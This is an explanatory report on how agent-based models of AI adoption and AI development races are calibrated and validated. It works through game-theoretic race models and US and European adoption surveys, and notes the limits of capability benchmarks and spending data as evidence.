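# Calibrating and validating agent-based models of AI races and AI diffusion

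## What calibration and validation mean for an agent-based model

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate actors, called agents, follow stated rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. Economists, ecologists and epidemiologists have used such models for decades. In work on artificial intelligence, the agents are usually developers, firms or states, and the modeller wants to know how fast they will build or adopt AI, whether they will take precautions, and how much they will copy one another. Calibration means choosing the model's parameter values, or a probability distribution over them, so that its output agrees with data. Validation means checking whether the model represents the real process well enough for its stated purpose.

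The simplest way to forecast adoption is to draw a curve through past figures and extend it, which treats the whole population as a single object. *A Critical Guide to Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics* (Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum, 2007) lists, among the typical ingredients of agent-based models, agents that differ from each other and decisions that depend directly on what other agents chose before. Both seem to matter for AI, where a few developers watch each other's releases and a law firm has different reasons to buy a tool than a steelworks has. Actors may also change course. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) gives the rapid adoption of AI as an example of a new situation in which theoretical models help economists anticipate how people might respond. Unlike an extended curve, an agent-based model can include such responses,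 though it will represent them only as well as the modeller's rule does.

### A hundred firms and one rule

Suppose there are 100 firms and a new AI tool. Every month, each firm that does not yet use the tool adopts it with probability

p + q × (share of firms already using it).

The parameter p represents influences on adoption that don't depend on a firm's peers, such as advertising, and q represents the influence of other users. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, each firm has a 2% chance of adopting in the first month, when nobody has the tool. Once a quarter of the firms have it, each of the others has a 12% chance of adopting per month.

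Frank Bass's 1969 model describes how a new product spreads through a market as a whole, without representing individual buyers. In *Agent-based modeling in marketing*, Rand and Rust (2011) built an agent-based version of it to show marketing researchers how to do agent-based modeling rigorously.

The simulation has four parts. The states are what changes as it runs, in this case whether each firm has adopted the tool. The rule turns this month's states into next month's. The parameters, p and q, are the numbers in the rule that stay fixed for the whole run. The last part is the random draws. Each month the computer picks a number between 0 and 1 for every firm without the tool, and the firm adopts if that number is below its adoption probability. The general definition that Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona propose has the same structure, but it also allows agents to have fixed attributes, such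 as size or industry, and includes variables that belong to the whole system, such as a price. All of these, together with the past, determine a probability distribution over what happens next.

Because the rule only fixes probabilities, a single run is weak evidence about the model. On average two firms adopt in the first month, but in about 13% of runs none do, and in about 5% five or more do. With the same p and q, a run that starts with five adopters enters the second month with an adoption probability of 4% for the remaining firms, against 2% in a run that starts with none, and the additional adopters it gains raise the probability further. A modeller who ran the program once and saw a fast take-off could easily attribute it to the parameters when it was due to luck.

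The remedy is to run the model many times at the same settings and look at the spread of results. Rand and Rust did 30 runs for each set of parameters and averaged them. The average is useful, but the spread is also a result. If more than half the firms have the tool by a given month in 21 of 30 runs, the model implies a probability of roughly 70% for that event.

Early luck of this kind causes path dependence, meaning that chance events near the start change the later course. In the small model it only affects timing, since every firm eventually adopts when p is above zero. Other models can settle into more than one state. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) has agents whose skills drift towards one level when they work alone and another when they use AI. Its simulations with 20,000 agents took distinct paths from four different starting combinations of adoption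 and skill. In a system like that, an early accident could plausibly affect where the system settles as well as when. We can observe only one such path in the real world, and we can't rerun it.

### Checking the program, fitting it and testing it

Verification means checking that the program does what its description says. It comes before any comparison of the model with data and requires no facts about the world. Rand and Rust set p to 0 and q to 1, so nobody should ever adopt because there is nobody to copy. Then they set p to 1 and q to 0, so everybody should adopt in the first month. They also tried six randomly chosen settings and looked for absurd results, such as a negative adoption rate.

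Their own article contains an example of why this matters. The description of the model gives the adoption probability as p plus q times the share of adopters. The program instead makes two random draws, one against p and one against q times the share, and the agent adopts if either succeeds. In the case above, where a quarter of firms have adopted, this gives a probability of 11.8% instead of 12%. That gap is harmless, but with larger values of p and q, a reader who reprogrammed the model from the formula would get different curves and not know why.

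The next step is calibration. A modeller can sometimes take a parameter straight from a survey or an earlier study. Otherwise, they usually search for values that make the simulated output resemble the data, often by comparing summary statistics that can be computed from both, such as the share of adopters after a year. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona point out that estimation, strictly speaking, is a search for the correct parameter values, while calibration is a search for values that make the model match the data, correct or not. Many people use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a model with the wrong p and q, or the wrong rule altogether, can still produce a curve that matches the data.

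Forecasters use "calibration" in a different sense, which causes confusion. They call a forecaster well calibrated if events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A better name for that property is forecast reliability. A modeller can tune p and q until the simulated curve matches the last two years of data and still get probabilities for the next two years that are far too confident. Checking reliability also requires many forecasts with known outcomes, whereas one data series is enough to calibrate a model.

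Validation covers several checks that differ a lot in strength. Tesfatsion's online guide for economists, *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models*, separates four: whether the inputs are sensible, whether the processes inside the model resemble the real ones, whether the output matches the data used to build the model, and whether the output forecasts data that the modeller withheld or that arrived later. A modeller can check the first two for the adoption model without running it, for instance by asking whether firms know even roughly what share of their peers use a tool.

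A good match on the third check is weak support for the model, because the modeller picked the parameters to achieve it. Testing therefore needs held-out data, which the modeller keeps out of both model building and calibration. With three years of monthly adoption figures, for example, the modeller might fit p and q to the first two years and compare the model's output with the third. If the modeller changes the rule after seeing a poor match in the third year, that year becomes calibration data.

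Rand and Rust compared their averaged runs with historical sales of eight household products. The squared correlation between simulated and real sales (1 would be a perfect linear match) ranged from 0.25 for televisions to 0.98 for the best case, and the agent-based version did better than Bass's original model on six of the eight products. Rand and Rust took their parameter values from Bass, who had fitted them to sales of the same products in the same years. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the agent-based version behaves like Bass's model, but it doesn't show whether either model could have forecast those sales in advance.

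### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Calibrating a model requires a measure of how well parameter values fit the data. The classical measure is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under those values. Suppose 20 of the 100 firms use the tool, and 8 of the other 80 adopt it in the next month. With p fixed at 0.02, we can compare two candidate values of q. If q is 0.4, each of the 80 firms had a 10% chance of adopting, and the probability of exactly 8 adoptions is about 0.147. If q is 0.1, each had a 4% chance, and the probability is about 0.010. The observed result is therefore almost fifteen times as probable under the higher value.

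How much anyone should believe in the higher value also depends on where they began. The prior is the probability distribution over parameters before the data come in, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

posterior = likelihood × prior ÷ overall probability of the data.

A modeller who began with 50% on each value of q ends with about 94% on 0.4. One who began 95% sure that q was 0.1 ends with about 44% on 0.4. One month of data has moved both of them a long way and they still disagree, which is a fair picture of what happens when the record is short. (In practice q could take any value in a range, so prior and posterior are curves, and a wide posterior means that the data leave a lot open.)

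That calculation was easy because every firm had the same chance of adopting, every firm saw the same share, and the modeller knew the count at the start and end of the month. It becomes much harder if each firm watches only a few business partners, the data omit who those partners are, and the statistical office publishes only a single total at the end of the year. A hundred firms that each adopt in one of twelve months or not at all have 13^100 possible histories, or about 10^111. The likelihood of the published total is the combined probability of all the histories that end at that total, across every network of partners that might have existed, so writing it as a formula and evaluating it is impractical.

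Platt (2019), in *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models using Neural Networks*, writes that a tractable likelihood is out of reach for agent-based models "in all but a few exceptional cases". Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* that the likelihood does exist, but only implicitly, in the software. Each run of the program draws a sample from it, so runs at the same parameters give different outputs, but the program does not calculate how probable a particular output was. Modellers therefore simulate at many parameter settings and compare the results with the data.

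### Showing that something can happen, and showing that it did

How much calibration and validation a model needs depends on what its builder claims for it. Marks (2011), in *Validation and Model Selection*, distinguishes demonstration models, which show that some phenomenon can occur, from descriptive models, which are meant to track actual history. His example of a demonstration is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which households move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and quite mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model shows that sharp segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but not what caused segregation in any actual city. In Marks's terms, a simulation establishes that a mechanism is sufficient for a pattern, but it is much harder to show that the mechanism is necessary.

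Plenty of current work on technology adoption is demonstrative, sometimes openly so. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) presents "an explanatory mechanism model, not a forecast", which is not fitted to any specific industry. In its simulations, adoption cascades appear when firms imitate adopters conditional on performance, but not when firms adopt at a rate set from outside or simply follow the crowd, the two forces that p and q represent in the small model above. This result about mechanisms would hold even if no real industry had ever behaved this way. The paper also refers to a "calibrated regime", so readers cannot tell from the word "calibrated" alone which data, if any, the numbers are based on.

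Thought experiments and predictive models both need verification, because a bug invalidates an existence proof as much as a forecast. For a thought experiment, Rand and Rust consider it enough that the output reproduces a stylised fact, a broad regularity such as the S-shape of adoption curves. Many different rules produce S-curves, so passing this test does little to identify the right ones. For a predictive model, they require real data. Where there is only one history to compare with many runs, they ask that it fall within the spread of the simulated outcomes. This test is more demanding, but a model can also pass because its runs vary so widely that almost any history would fall among them.

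Marks's own example shows how much the two standards can differ. He simulated three rival brands of ground coffee, each choosing weekly prices to maximise its profit, and ran a search procedure three times to evolve their pricing strategies, producing three models. He then compared each model with 50 weeks of prices from a supermarket chain, which he had not used to estimate the models' parameters. On his measure of distance, where 0 means identical and 96 is the maximum, the models were 54, 68 and 92 away from the real prices. Pairs of random series are at least 80 apart 95% of the time, so he could not distinguish the third model's resemblance to history from chance. Yet all three models had the same profit-seeking agents and came from the same procedure, and he could have used any of them to show that such agents can generate shifting prices.

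A descriptive model can be used to forecast the future as well as describe the past. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) attempts this, using simulation to estimate a posterior over the model's parameters because the likelihood is unknown. Such a model should be published with a record of its forecasts on data not used to fit it. Most published models of AI races, in which developers choose between slower development with precautions and faster development without them, are demonstrations. They can show that competition can drive out precautions under certain assumptions, but estimating the probability that it will do so among actual developers requires different evidence.

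## Models of an AI race and the parameters they leave open

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when people copy those who do well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used it in *To regulate or not* to build what has become the standard AI race game. They asked when developers would skip safety precautions and when a regulator should step in. They analysed the game mostly with formulas, but it has the same four parts as the adoption model above.

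### The race, round by round

Two developers race to reach supremacy in some area of AI, which takes W rounds at normal speed. In each round, a developer plays Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs c and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe avoids that cost and moves it forward s steps, where s > 1, so a developer that always plays Unsafe finishes in W/s rounds.

In each round, the developers also divide a market for intermediate AI products, worth b, in proportion to their speed. If s is 1.5, an Unsafe developer gets 60% of the market when its rival plays Safe. There is some chance in every round that outsiders discover the unsafe conduct, and then the developer earns nothing from that round. Whoever finishes first takes a prize B, which is much larger than b, and developers who tie split it.

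An Unsafe developer may also suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The probability is p for a developer that always plays Unsafe, p/2 for one that plays Unsafe half the time, and zero for one that always plays Safe. This p is unrelated to the p of the adoption model. Han and colleagues consider developers that always play Safe, developers that always play Unsafe, and conditional developers that start with Safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

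So far this is a game between two developers. The evolutionary part comes from placing them in a population of Z developers, usually 100, in which everyone's payoff is an average over possible opponents. From time to time a developer A compares its payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another developer B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The parameter β is the selection intensity. At β = 0, A copies B with a probability of 50%, regardless of what each earns. If B earns 10 more than A, the probability is 52% when β is 0.01, 73% when β is 0.1, and almost 100% when β is 1.

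Developers also occasionally switch to a random strategy, at a mutation rate μ. Han and colleagues assume that μ is so small that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears, so they never need to give μ a value. All developers then nearly always use the same strategy, and the main output is the long-run share of time the population spends in each strategy.

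### Where the two thresholds come from

Suppose the prize is so large that B/W is far above b. We can then ignore the income from intermediate products, the cost of precautions and the risk of discovery. The average payoff per round for a developer is approximately:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays Safe** | B/2W | 0 |
| **Developer plays Unsafe** | (1 − p) × sB/W | (1 − p) × sB/2W |

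Two Safe developers split the prize B after W rounds. An Unsafe developer facing a Safe rival wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, an average of sB/W per round, and keeps it with probability 1 − p.

Everyone is better off if all play Safe than if all play Unsafe when B/2W > (1 − p) × sB/2W, which simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether Safe will spread is a separate question. In a large population, a single Safe developer is more likely to convert an Unsafe population than the reverse when the two payoffs in the Safe row add up to more than the two in the Unsafe row. Game theorists call this risk dominance. Here it requires B/2W > (1 − p) × 3sB/2W, or

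p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Both results agree with the conditions that Han and colleagues give. The approximation is also accurate for the values they use for a short race (B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a 50% chance of discovery). Restoring the small terms moves the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.77 and leaves the lower one at 0.33.

Between the thresholds, individual and collective interests conflict. With s = 1.5, p = 0.6 and B/W = 100, two Safe developers each earn 50 per round. If one switches to Unsafe, it expects 60 and its rival gets nothing, but if both switch, each expects 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. They advise against it below the lower threshold, because developers as a group earn more by being Unsafe. Above the upper threshold, Safe spreads without regulation.

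The policy advice is therefore sensitive to s. For s = 1.5 the conflict zone runs from about 0.33 to 0.78, and for s = 2 it runs from 0.50 to 0.83. At a setback probability of 0.4, the advice is to regulate developers if s = 1.5 and to leave them alone if s = 2, with the change at s = 1.67. The upper threshold also depends on the number of developers in each race. With N developers it is 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five developers and s = 1.5, the conflict zone runs from about 0.33 to 0.94.

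The speed advantage, s, enters the thresholds only because Han and colleagues average payoffs per round. Two Unsafe developers share the same prize as two Safe ones but get it sooner, so they earn more per round. If we instead add up payoffs over a single race, s cancels out. All-Safe is then better whenever p is above zero, and imitation favours Safe when p is above 2/3. Averaging per round is reasonable for firms that go straight from one product race to the next, but it is harder to justify for a race that happens once.

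I also wouldn't read "better for everyone" too literally, since welfare in this model is the average payoff of the developers.

The model leaves out customers and bystanders, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable when s is 1.5. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the rival as well. The thresholds for a short race stayed the same, because a Safe developer with an Unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little left to lose in a disaster.

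In the upper part of the conflict zone, an industry that starts out Safe could stay Safe for longer than in the rest of the zone, even though Unsafe prevails in the long run. With s = 1.5 and p = 0.7, a developer whose rival plays Safe expects 50 from staying Safe and 45 from switching to Unsafe. The starting point could therefore matter more than the threshold for a forecast of the next few years.

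All of this assumes a short race. When W is very large, the income from each round outweighs the prize, and the advice can reverse. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of discovery, developers as a group do better by playing Unsafe when p is below 0.5, but imitation favours conditional developers over Unsafe ones once p exceeds 0.25. At p = 0.4, Han and colleagues would have the regulator encourage risk-taking in a long race and restrain it in a short one (for s = 1.5).

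### Putting the developers on a network

In the basic game, any developer can meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues let developers compete with and copy only their neighbours on a network. They simulated each developer individually, so theirs is an agent-based model in the full sense. They first connected every developer to every other and confirmed that the simulation reproduced the results of the earlier formulas. They call this validation, but by this report's definitions it is verification.

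The results hardly changed on a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours. On scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe play became much rarer in the conflict zone of the short race, especially when a developer's neighbours were also linked to each other. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected developers permanently Safe. In the long race, doing this to only the largest hub in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to turn the whole population Safe, even where the developers would have earned more by being Unsafe.

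These simulations are weak evidence that a regulator need only deal with the largest companies, because they add up a developer's payoffs over all its links. A hub with 50 neighbours therefore runs 50 races and can win 50 prizes. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each payoff by the number of links, the benefit of the scale-free network nearly disappeared. Adding up payoffs makes sense for a company that sells in many separate markets, but not for a prize that can be won only once. Cimpeanu and colleagues also say they cannot be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like.

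### Races without imitation

Other modellers assume that each side works out its best choice instead of copying. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose any safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Unlike teams in the basic game, these teams also care who wins. Their "enmity" ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival's success, to 1, where it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

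The model's most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.5. In equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone, the probability of disaster is 25% if neither team knows either capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if both capabilities are public. A modeller fitting this game to real developers would therefore need to know what those developers know about each other, an input that the game of Han and colleagues does not include.

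Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the timing of an investment instead. Two states decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Let V be its value if it works, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss to each state if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

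leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state therefore prefers to lead when V exceeds I/π, however large the catastrophe would be. Deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, these thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where each state deploys at an expected loss to avoid coming second. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 62.5 but does not change the lower one.

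The argument depends heavily on what happens if a state waits. In the comparison above, the rival deploys instead, with the same probability of safety. If the rival responded by waiting too, and both used the time for safety research, D would no longer cancel. Tan contrasts the result that D cancels with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster is large enough. Better estimates of D would not settle which model applies. That would require evidence on how rivals respond when one side slows down.

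### Which parameters could anyone measure?

Han and colleagues write that there is "no easy access to data describing this AI race" and give this as a reason for building a theoretical model. They also call the model directly useful for policy makers. Both can be true only if policy makers can still find out, at least roughly, which zone the real race is in.

| Parameter | Values in Han and colleagues | What a modeller would have to measure |
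|---|---|---|
| b, income per round | 4 | Revenue from current AI products |
| c, cost of precautions | 1 | Spending that a developer would drop if it ignored safety |
| s, speed advantage | Usually 1.5 | Development time with and without precautions |
| Chance of discovery | 0 to 1 | Share of unsafe conduct that outsiders find out about |
| p, setback probability | 0 to 1 | How often Unsafe developers lose everything |
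| W, length of the race | 100 or 1,000,000 in most cases | Distance to a finish line |
| B, final prize | 10,000 | Value of getting there first |
| β, selection intensity | 0.001 to 1 | How strongly developers copy higher earners |
| μ, mutation rate | Close to 0 | How often developers change course for no visible reward |

Income is the easiest to measure, because companies report revenue. The cost of precautions is harder, because tests that make a model safer often make it a better product too, and people will disagree about how much of the expense to count as spending on safety. Neither affects the thresholds of the short race, which depend only on s and p.

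A speed advantage (s) of 1.5 means that precautions take up a third of a Safe developer's time. If safety work adds two months to a project that would otherwise take twelve, s is about 1.17 and the conflict zone runs from 0.14 to 0.71. Project schedules could provide a rough estimate of s, but nobody builds the same frontier system both with and without precautions, so the estimate would depend on someone's judgement of how long the work would have taken without them.

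The setback probability, p, is much harder to estimate. AI companies have had accidents, but the model defines a setback as an event that destroys everything a developer has gained, and it assumes that the risk rises linearly with the share of Unsafe rounds. If ten fully Unsafe developers each finished a race without a setback, that record would still be compatible with any p up to 0.26 at the 95% confidence level. A modeller could ask experts for a prior instead, but the resulting forecast would be based mainly on their opinion. The chance of discovery is also hard to estimate, because the records omit conduct that nobody discovered.

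W and B only make sense if the race has a finish line, and people disagree about whether it does. A modeller doesn't have to decide what a "round" is, because a race is short if B is much larger than bW, the income available over the entire race, and long if B is much smaller. With the values in the table, the two are equal at W = 2,500. But the modeller still has to put a number on the prize, which is hard to infer from a company's market value because that value reflects both the chance of winning the prize and expected income from ordinary products.

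The selection intensity looks like something one could estimate by watching companies copy each other. The difficulty is that β always multiplies a difference in payoffs, so its value means nothing until the payoffs have units. Population size causes further trouble. With only Safe and Unsafe strategies and rare mutations, the formulas imply that the time spent all-Safe, divided by the time spent all-Unsafe, is about

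e^(βZΔ/2),

where Δ is the sum of the two Safe payoffs minus the sum of the two Unsafe ones. In the example with p = 0.6, Δ is 50 + 0 − 60 − 30 = −40. With 100 developers, the population is Safe about 12% of the time if β is 0.001 and practically never if β is 0.01. Doubling β and halving the number of developers gives almost the same answer, so data on these long-run shares could not separate the two even in principle.

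Published values of β vary widely. Han and colleagues mostly use 0.1, while Cimpeanu and colleagues use 1 with the same prize and income, citing laboratory experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) fits a related model to the choices of human players. The best fit was β = 0.01 and μ = 0.05, compared with reference values of 2 and 0.02, but like the other values, these do not come from observing AI companies.

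Beliefs may be easier to measure than some of the quantities in the table. *To Regulate or Not*, the journal version, notes in its abstract that belief in a race can create one even if there was none to begin with. Researchers could survey developers about how large they think the prize is and how likely they think a setback is. The imitation rule cannot use the answers, because its developers respond only to payoffs, not to expectations, but Tan's model can. If a state believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.6, then D no longer cancels, and a D of 100 adds 20 to the expected gain from going first. In the example above, this is twice the cost of deployment, so the state would want to deploy first even if the technology were worth nothing.

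## The records available for AI capability, adoption and past technology races

Public records exist for few parameters of the race game. Adoption models have more data, because statistical offices, universities and payment companies have counted AI users for several years. But these counts cover different things, and the question used for the most detailed one has changed twice.

### One survey and three questions

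The most frequent official record is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which gives a new reading every two weeks. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million firms with employees into six panels and surveys each panel every 12 weeks for a year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data*. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". By September 2025 the share was 10%, according to EIG, a US think tank.

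In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers tasks like writing advertisements or sorting tax records. The share under the new wording was 17.3%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultancy's tabulation of the Bureau's results, shows it rising to 24.6% by early October 2026.

The Census Bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order. The new version asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first survey with the new wording, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, as reported in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the wording caused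 the rise. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share of users rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. A modeller therefore has to decide how to interpret "do not know" answers before saying whether adoption rose or fell that fortnight.

Small movements in this series mean little. The share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026, but it is unlikely that one user in fourteen gave up AI in two weeks. Each survey gets about 20,000 responses, and in a simple random sample of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.8 points. The Bureau's weighting adds to the noise, and neighbouring readings come from different panels. A model with a two-week step therefore should not be tuned to reproduce every dip.

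Nonresponse may be a bigger problem. The response rate was around 10% during a period when the Bureau asked extra questions about AI, according to a document published by the National Academies. The Bureau adjusts its estimates for nonresponse, but an adjustment based on size or industry would not help if firms that use AI are more willing to answer than similar firms that don't.

### What the change of question does to a fit

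In the small adoption model from the start of this report, q is the influence of other users. Setting p to zero keeps the arithmetic simple and means that firms only copy each other. The odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) then grow by a factor of about e^q per month, so two readings of the adoption rate are enough to calculate q. The last column of the table uses each estimate of q to project adoption from 24.6% in October 2026.

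| Readings used | First and last | Months apart | q per month | Forecast for October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old question only | 3.7% and 10% | 24 | 0.044 | 49% |
| Broader question only | 17.3% and 24.6% | 10.6 | 0.042 | 47% |
| Both joined together | 3.7% and 24.6% | 36.5 | 0.059 | 57% |

The new wording added about 7 points at once, as much as growth added over the next 46 weeks. In the joined series, the model can fit this jump only as imitation, so its estimate of q is at least a third too high and its forecast is 8 to 10 points higher. The first two rows agree closely partly by luck, since each uses only two readings. All three forecasts assume that every firm will eventually adopt.

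A better model would also simulate the survey question. It could track whether each firm uses AI in production and whether it uses AI anywhere in the business. The modeller would then calculate the share of simulated firms that meet the definition in the Bureau's question at the time, and compare it with the published share. A simpler alternative is to add one parameter, about 1.8 here, that multiplies the odds of a "yes" from November 2025 onwards.

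A model with several industries needs more than one such parameter. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve, compares the two questions by industry. Reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, and by 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. Scaling the old figures by the national ratio of 1.73 would instead give 8% for manufacturing and 39% for professional services. A model that allows for a jump in November 2025 also can't detect a real acceleration in the same month. To separate the two, the Bureau would have to put both questions to comparable firms in the same weeks.

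The old question also misled people about the trend. Shortly before the new series appeared, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop among firms with more than 250 employees. On the broader question, Willison's six-survey average for firms of that size rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Large firms may really have paused in autumn 2025, but the pause was temporary. A modeller who estimated a ceiling on adoption that November would probably have put it close to the level already reached.

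### Why other surveys give much higher figures

Allen compares three US estimates of AI adoption for late 2025: 18% of firms in the Census survey, 41% of workers in a household survey that asks about generative AI, and 78% in a survey of executives. The 78% figure is weighted by employment, so it approximates the share of the workforce whose employer uses AI. Weighting matters because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but have 56% of the jobs. If all of these firms adopted AI and no others did, adoption would be 0.9% by firm count and 56% by employment. A model whose agents are all the same size cannot match both shares.

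Allen thinks that differences in samples and units are probably the main reason for the gap, but the Census Bureau's data suggest that weighting by employment explains less than a quarter of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The two employment-weighted figures still differ by 46 points. Differences in who answers and what they count as use probably explain much of the rest. Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in a Census form, and Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to report it.

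Firms that report using AI may use it very little. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. A modeller who counts these firms as adopters shouldn't also assume that adoption makes firms more productive.

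Surveys by consultancies and banks often question a selected group. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but the respondents were managers and professionals around the world, not a random sample of firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses. In the same year, only 21% to 24% of US firms with fewer than 50 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Business owners who sign up for a training programme are probably more willing than average to try new tools.

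Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents mean by "use". The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, when the Census figure was about 24%. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card provider, so they describe Ramp's customers rather than businesses in general. They also miss the use of free tools.

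Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees and reported that 8% used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The 2025 figure is not directly comparable with the similar American one, because most US firms have fewer than ten employees and would not be in a European sample. The OECD compiles national surveys, including Eurostat's, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses Eurostat, OECD and McKinsey figures side by side but does not merge them, because they cover different populations and use different definitions. An agent-based model could use several of these sources together if it simulated each sample and question separately.

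Most of these sources publish only totals. Data on when each firm adopted AI would help with a model in which firms imitate each other. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, provide such data for 510 large US companies. They extracted the paragraphs about AI from each company's annual report to the stock market regulator and had a language model score them from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI is central to the business). The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025.

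Yu and colleagues found that industries' average scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census results and 0.87 with Ramp's 2025 figures. This is good evidence that the scores rank industries correctly, but a diffusion model also needs the year of adoption, which this comparison barely tests. A company may use AI for years before mentioning it to investors, or start mentioning it because its competitors do. A model fitted to these scores could easily reproduce the spread of AI mentions in annual reports instead of the spread of AI use.

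### Capability and spending

Models of AI races need an estimate of how fast developers are improving their AI systems. METR, which tests AI systems, measures each system's time horizon. This is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. These figures imply a doubling every 113 days.

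Two months after publishing these time horizon estimates, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered the later model's value by the full 20% and left the earlier model's unchanged, the doubling time would become 130 days. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 88 at the original rate and about 49 with the 130-day doubling time.

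METR also considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because its task set has too few long tasks. Its result for Claude Mythos Preview, published in May 2026, was "at least 16 hours". A modeller who enters this as 16 will conclude that progress has slowed. The correct likelihood for this result is the probability, under the model, that the horizon is 16 hours or more.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which is why combining tests helps. Published values can change between editions of the index. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another. Such changes have been small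 so far, but testing a forecast fairly requires the figures as they stood when the forecast was made.

The points also have no natural unit. The race game requires a number of steps to a finish line, but neither series shows where that line is. The series can still show how far one developer is behind another and how quickly it catches up.

Capital expenditure is the most reliable of these records, since listed companies report it every quarter. According to Yu and colleagues, fewer than half a dozen firms account for the technology sector's large increases over two years. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $115–135 billion in 2026. Actual spending can differ from these plans, which companies also revise. Alphabet, Google's parent company, began 2026 with a planned range of $175–185 billion and had raised it to $195–205 billion by July, SiliconANGLE reported.

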